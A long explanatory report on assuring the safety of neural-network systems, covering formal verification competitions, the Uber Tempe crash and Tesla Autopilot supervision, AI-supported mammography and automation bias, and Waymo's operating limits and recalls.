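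Current tools are much faster. In the 2026 competition, three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. Reluplex took 110 hours to prove one property on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. PyRAT, developed mainly at the French research centre CEA, proved the same property on all 45 networks in less than three seconds each, not counting start-up time. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement.

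### Larger networks

The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on ACAS Xu and on four sets of image problems, most of which test whether small changes to an image can alter the network's answer.

| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
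| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, while the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 but use operations that are harder to bound. Difficulty also depends on how much of the image may change, and in some of the VGG-16 problems only one pixel could change.

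The object-detector problems are the closest to pedestrian detection. The verifier had to prove that the detector would still find the same object with at least one box after any permitted change to the image. The images were only 52 pixels square, and the detector was much smaller than the original YOLO. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other. This result deserves caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Also, the people who designed the transformer problems had mostly removed images with known counterexamples, so the scoring was unlikely to expose a false proof.

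The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that engineers would not have to trust the verifier. This matters more as AI writes more of these tools. An AI coding agent wrote most of the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, over two months, and Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Each ACAS Xu property describes a single decision, but a collision results from a series of them. Every second, a network gives advice, both aircraft move, and their new positions become the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether such a series could end in a near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.

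They made the task as easy as possible for the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, angles and speeds to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep the states in which their advice leads to the near-collision.
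4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is where an encounter begins.

If every group runs out of earlier states, the system is safe, provided it rounds its inputs the same way. If some path reaches the start of an encounter, the researchers replay that encounter with the original networks and exact inputs.

The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment, the network's input for the intruder's direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

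Random testing would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, simulations produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters, or about one in 21 million. The backward search found a near-collision in which the avoiding aircraft flew at 964 feet per second, but in 150 million such simulations, no near-collision involved an avoiding aircraft faster than 343 feet per second.

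Bak and Tran proved safety for a version with rounded inputs when the avoiding aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Their results show that a network can satisfy many sensible properties and still steer an aircraft into a near-collision, but they concern an early prototype and are not evidence that a system in service is unsafe.

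*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a proof that any controller choosing only from certain permitted actions will avoid a collision for an unlimited time. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses one of those actions. The logic resembles that of a verified backup controller, but the check happens before the flight. For a vertical collision-avoidance system in level flight, two of these checks succeeded in about 20 minutes each.

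### Objections to the proofs

Nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so verifiers usually start from one photograph and allow each pixel to change slightly. Some problems in the competition instead describe physical changes, but these are tiny. In one set of 100 problems, the camera turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree or moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers in less than a microsecond. The winner proved 93 of these problems.

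One approach is to describe images indirectly, using a second network that generates them from a few numbers. The competition included a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Its designers joined it to an image generator whose inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Several tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 properties and refuting one. This method is an advance because it lets engineers state a property in terms of position and heading, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

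A stable answer can also be wrong. A network that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust, since no change to the image alters its output. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network keeps the correct label under every permitted change. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the main measure in this field. Certified accuracy excludes stable mistakes, but it covers only the test images, so a score of 90% gives no proof about the next image the camera takes.

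Proofs can also fail because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of each operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images that networks misclassified when run, although a verifier had ruled such images out. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that, because of rounding, Reluplex could not give a complete guarantee.

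The rounding problem has known solutions, unlike the pedestrian problem. A verifier can include the largest possible rounding error in its bounds, or engineers can use a network that calculates only with whole numbers. They can also try to verify the program that will run on the vehicle, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for tools that attempt this. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their formulas. All these methods require the arithmetic in the proof to match the arithmetic on the vehicle.

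### Training for provability

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for all permitted changes to each image, usually with simple intervals like those in the small example. It then penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong label. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight, but it also limits how closely the network can fit the data.

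Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with one of the best current methods. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Each colour value in an image is a level from 0 to 255.

| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
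| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, guaranteeing a network against pixel changes of two levels, which a person would hardly notice, lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by more than ten percentage points. For a pedestrian detector, a loss of this size could do more harm than the guarantee prevents, because ordinary images are far more common than deliberately altered ones.

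The certified figures may understate how robust the networks are. For a wider network trained for changes of two levels, the verifier proved robustness on 60.3% of the test images and reached no result on another 14.3% after 1,000 seconds each. The true figure could be as high as 74.6%.

The loss in accuracy may also shrink. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) points out that researchers have usually tuned each method for one balance between accuracy and robustness, and have not systematically explored the others. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that networks trained to resist attacks without a proof are still substantially less accurate than ordinary networks, though the gap has narrowed.

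### Use in certified products

None of the research described here reports a certified or fielded product that relies on a proof about a neural network, though a company could have one without publishing the details. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies and lists limited real-world validation among the field's persistent gaps.

Aviation has the networks most suitable for proofs, with few inputs and precise specifications. Even so, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional aviation assurance only up to level C, the middle of five levels, and only for selected applications. In the paper's collision-avoidance design, a network reproduces at least 97% of the original table, and a small table corrects the rest. For the simplified horizontal system, the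 network and small table together are almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The design's guarantee covers every point on the table's grid but not the values between them, which a proof over continuous ranges would cover.

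## Human supervision

Nobody can yet prove that a neural network will recognise every pedestrian or tumour, so carmakers and hospitals often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. The term "human supervision" covers three jobs, which require very different things of that person.

| Job | What the person must notice | Time to act | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously and intervening | A mistake by the machine, often without any alert | Usually a few seconds | The road or sky, but little about what the software has detected or plans to do |
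| Taking over on request | The alert, then the hazard behind it | As long as the machine can carry on after the alert | A scene that the person may not have been watching |
| Deciding with a model's advice | That the advice is wrong | Usually minutes or longer | The same image or data as the model, plus its advice |

Drivers of Level 2 cars must watch continuously because these cars steer and keep their distance but cannot handle every hazard. Test-car operators also watch continuously, as did the safety pilots on the X-62A. A Level 3 car drives without constant supervision but can alert the driver to take over. Remote agents for robotaxis also respond to requests, though often after the car has stopped. Radiologists with AI support use a model's advice when they make decisions about scans.

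### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with one operator in the driver's seat.

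| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
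| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator starts to steer |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings.

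Uber's engineers had suppressed emergency braking because they worried about false alarms. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator. It then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision completely.

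Removing the one-second wait would have helped little by itself. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left. A calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, and that the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ Uber adopted after the accident would have cut it to about 23 mph.

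The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory brake active. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also showed that the brake could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

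With the factory automatic braking off, the operator was the main safeguard. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

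Other Uber operators had also been distracted. Uber banned phones and had cameras facing its operators. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they still found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. About five months before the accident, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. When it resumed testing, it restored the second person, kept the car's factory-installed automatic braking on and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

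### Why people stop watching

NTSB attributes the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. NTSB cites research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and concludes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. People also detect failures less reliably when failures are rarer.

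Better software does not always make a supervised car safer. Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them. One mistake then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If an update cuts mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver becomes less watchful and catches only 90%, one mistake still goes uncaught every 100,000 miles.

Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, provide evidence about ordinary drivers. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 crashes of this type, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

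| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The investigators could also identify the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. Most drivers therefore had enough time to react but did not use it.

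Checking that drivers hold the steering wheel did not ensure that they would intervene. Fortune reported in 2022 that, according to NHTSA, many of the drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action to avoid the crash. A car can easily detect a hand on the wheel, but this is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and found that Tesla was unusual in combining weak checks on driver engagement with few limits on use. Autopilot's automatic steering also switched off when a driver tried to adjust the steering, while other systems paused and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In 55 crashes, drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept running.

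These figures all come from crashes, so they leave out the times a driver noticed a hazard and avoided a crash. They cannot establish how often supervision works, or whether a supervised Tesla crashes more often than an ordinary car. NHTSA adds that Tesla does not learn of every Autopilot crash, because it receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices.

#### The recall and later inquiries

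In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to install software with stronger controls against misuse. By January 2026 it had updated almost 99% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The update's effectiveness is less clear. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes involving updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. In tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

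A separate inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also needs a supervising driver. NHTSA (2026) moved this inquiry to a more advanced stage in March. It had found crashes in which the system did not detect that road conditions were impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. In these crashes, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who waited for an alert would have had little or no time to respond.

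### How long a takeover takes

To measure takeover times, researchers usually put drivers in a simulator, sound an alert while the automation is driving, and record how long they take to steer, brake or switch the automation off. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing another task that required them to look away from the road.

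Takeover times also vary widely within a single experiment. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph, without an emergency, and found that they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Ten seconds' notice is therefore enough for an average driver but not for the slowest, so the car needs a fallback for drivers who don't respond in time.

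These times may also understate how much time a driver needs, because a driver can grab the wheel within three seconds without yet knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond quickly to an alert even though she was watching the road poorly. But the alert before the collision came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver. Similarly, Fortune reports that Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, on average, in the crashes that NHTSA investigated.

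A takeover request works only if the system detects the problem early enough for the driver to respond. In Tempe, the software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an immediate alert would have been too late for most drivers. Takeover requests are better suited to predictable limits, such as the end of a mapped area, than to a pedestrian whom the software has misclassified.

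### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for human supervision comes from breast cancer screening, where a person has much more time to decide. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

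In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and a second read those of the women the software rated most likely to have cancer.

| Result | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
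| Women in the group | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The rate of cancer between screenings was 12% lower with AI support (HealthDay, 2026), but this difference was not statistically significant. There were about 82 such cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial did meet its main aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse than two radiologists on this measure.

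Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected in the AI group, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If two people read every mammogram in the standard group, a 44% saving means that about one in eight mammograms in the AI group had two readers and the rest had one.

AI support may have prevented fewer late diagnoses than the higher detection rate suggests. The published percentages imply that radiologists with AI support found about 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Without AI, radiologists might have found many of the other additional cancers at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. ecancer reports that women in the AI group were also less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancers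 between screenings, which is a more direct sign of benefit. The trial did not establish an effect on deaths.

The trial compared two complete ways of working, so its results include any harm from radiologists trusting the software too much. The benefits outweighed any such harm. The design does not show how often radiologists corrected the software or how often it misled them.

### Experiments with wrong advice

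In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues deliberately gave radiologists some wrong advice to measure how far it misled them. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

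| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts the comparison within each reader as a strength but warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with reading without AI, so part of the drop may reflect the loss of helpful advice. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read.

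In a newer eye-tracking study, radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The missing mark seems to have affected where they looked, as well as how they interpreted what they found.

Experience gave more protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. These errors were false alarms, which a doctor can dismiss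 by looking at the marked spot, whereas finding a cancer that the AI has missed requires searching the whole image.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor also has to be able to do the task without help, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or very large.

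The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons to be cautious about attributing the drop to AI alone. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma. But that adjustment cannot account for a change in workload or in which patients the doctors chose to examine without AI.

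However, an editorial on a later study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a "reassuring signal" that doctors can learn from the AI over time. The introduction to a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, describes evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce. It adds that studies in ordinary practice have questioned whether these systems improve detection as much as earlier randomised trials suggested. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but one study cannot establish how common it is.

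### Time, error rates and independent judgement

The clearest success and the clearest failures differ in how much time the human supervisor had. A radiologist can look at an image again or ask a colleague, while the operator in Tempe had at most four seconds. But extra time helps only if the person uses it to check. The radiologists who received wrong suggestions could also re-examine their images, and more than half of the drivers in NHTSA's sample could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds.

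How often the machine errs determines whether advice helps overall. Let a be a reader's accuracy after right advice, b the accuracy after wrong advice, and e the share of advice that is wrong. The reader's overall accuracy is

(1 − e)a + eb

If the same reader's accuracy without advice is u, the advice improves accuracy only when

e < (a − u)/(a − b)

The very experienced radiologists in the experiment were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues' comparison does not include their accuracy without advice. If that were 80%, the advice would help as long as less than about 6% of it was wrong. In the part of the experiment that included wrong suggestions, the error rate was 30%, so the experiment is a poor guide to the overall effect of a more accurate system. Readers may also become less watchful when errors are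 rarer, and so correct fewer of them. But even if the radiologists never corrected a wrong suggestion, the advice would still improve on 80% accuracy if less than about 3% of it was wrong.

This calculation weights all errors equally, which is reasonable for ratings on a scale but not for comparing a missed cancer with a false alarm. It also explains why advice can be useful even when people are poor at correcting it. Poor correction is not acceptable in a test car that relies on its operator for emergency braking, because each dangerous mistake the operator misses can kill someone.

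People can also form their own judgement before they see the advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated each mammogram alone and then saw the AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI's output showed something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Judging first leaves a record of what the person thought, but it doesn't prevent them from deferring to the AI afterwards.

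Even supervisors who recognise a finding correctly can follow a wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of a patient's risk. They changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly.

Hiding the AI's output from the radiologist altogether is a stricter way to keep their readings independent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes using AI as an independent reader in place of one of the two radiologists. The AI then cannot influence the remaining radiologist's first reading, and the hospital can measure how often both miss the same cancer. Someone still has to resolve disagreements between the two, and if that person knows which opinion came from the AI, they could again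 be biased towards it.

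## Limits on where a system operates, and correction in service

No supervisor or monitor catches every mistake, so developers also try to keep a learned component out of conditions where it often makes them. The permitted conditions are called the operational design domain. Developers fix errors that appear in service and widen the domain as the system improves. A limit protects people while engineers work on a fix. Once the operator lifts the limit, safety depends on whether the fix works.

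### How operators specify the limits

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the domain that California's motor vehicle department approved for the company's robotaxis in November 2025.

| Condition | What the approved domain allows |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads and car parks |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
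| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

Apart from the map and the rule on snow, this domain excludes very little. The United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping, by contrast, at first kept cars away from pedestrians altogether. Waymo sets narrower limits of its own inside the approved domain, and may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. The filing does not list these limits, so outsiders cannot check whether they are strict enough or whether the cars stay within them.

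### How a car detects that it is leaving its domain

Some limits are easy to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map, and an operator can stop sending cars to a district when a storm is forecast. Other limits require the car to recognise something on the road, such as a flooded lane or a row of cones. These are harder to enforce because the car must use its perception to detect conditions that its perception or planning handles badly. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs can help, but they miss many errors.

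A system must also respond correctly once it recognises a condition outside its limits. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo designs its cars to reach a minimal risk condition when they meet conditions outside their limits. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, this car detected the water, identified it as possibly impassable, and drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping.

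Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. These limits work before the car reaches the water, so they depend on predicting where floods will occur rather than on the car's cameras. About two weeks after the recall filing, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

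A broad limit is easier to enforce than a precise one. A car needs only a map to follow "no freeways", but to follow "no closed freeway lanes" it needs either a complete, current list of closures or the ability to detect every closure. However, the broad limit also rules out all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

### Widening the domain in stages

California's utilities regulator, which licenses passenger services, issues separate permits for free and paid rides, and for rides with and without a safety driver. Waymo received its first permit in July 2019 and its permit for paid driverless rides in August 2023.

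The area then grew in steps, listed in a decision by the regulator's staff, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026). Waymo's December 2022 application covered San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. The motor vehicle department added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and much more of the state in November 2025. The department had to approve each expansion in advance.

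When two regulators share oversight, neither may address some risks at a given step. San Diego's transit agency objected to the latest expansion because stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco blackout. The utilities regulator's staff rejected the protest because road safety belongs to the motor vehicle department, which had approved the larger area a month before the blackout. Before approving the expansion in August 2026, the staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions.

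### Do the limits reduce harm?

Waymo's freeway service is the closest thing to a test, because the company imposed and lifted the same limit more than once. *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025) reports that the company opened freeway rides in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers those of October and November.

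| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves its tracking of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June | | Waymo updates the software and returns to freeways from 25 June |
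| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California bans Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo leaves freeways nationwide |

Waymo's cars could not enter closed freeway lanes while they were kept off freeways. The hazard returned after Waymo lifted this limit, although the June update was meant to improve the recognition of construction zones. This is good evidence that the limit worked better than the update.

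It is weaker evidence that the limit prevented injuries. Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven events of October and November, and a freeway ban moves traffic onto other streets. If a ten-mile freeway trip becomes a twelve-mile trip through the city, where the crash rate per mile is twice as high, the expected number of crashes on that trip is 2.4 times what it was. In this example, the ban reduces crashes overall only if closed lanes and similar hazards had made the freeway more than 2.4 times as dangerous as it otherwise would be. Waymo's recall filings contain no such comparison.

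NHTSA's review of Tesla's Autopilot does not answer the question either, because the review could not separate the effect of Autopilot's few limits on where it can operate from the effect of its weak checks on the driver.

### Situations that a larger fleet meets

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, which, according to Rivers, appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, and the repair can be a software update sent to cars that stay in service.

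One recall covers cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that on 9 November three cars drove into lanes marked with cones, three days after an update intended to reduce exposure to closed lanes. Waymo is still working on a permanent fix. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the zones the cars entered.

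The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

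In a third situation, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In a rolling roadblock, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, notes that people new to California may not know the manoeuvre either, but they slow down and stay behind the police.

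A small trial can easily miss a rare situation. Suppose a car meets a rolling roadblock once in two million freeway miles. A hundred cars that each drive 50 freeway miles a day will meet one every 400 days on average, and a 90-day trial has an 80% chance of meeting none. A fleet of 4,000 such cars will meet one every ten days on average. Operators should expect each expansion to expose new errors, and they need a way to detect those errors and quickly reimpose earlier limits.

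This explanation fits the closed lanes less well, because roadworks are common and Waymo had known since April that its cars sometimes drove into them. Wider operation exposed the problem in the spring, but by November it mainly showed that the repair was incomplete.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that folds out from its side. Waymo cars kept passing such buses in Austin and Atlanta. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation.

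Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. These features had caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on past the stop arm.

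| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes it |
| October | Waymo investigates a rise in such events and finds the fault; NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
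| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after asking a remote agent about it |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new query into the repair |

Waymo's field monitoring worked to some extent, since it found the event of 22 September without a police citation. The company still took eight weeks from that event to complete the correction. It linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

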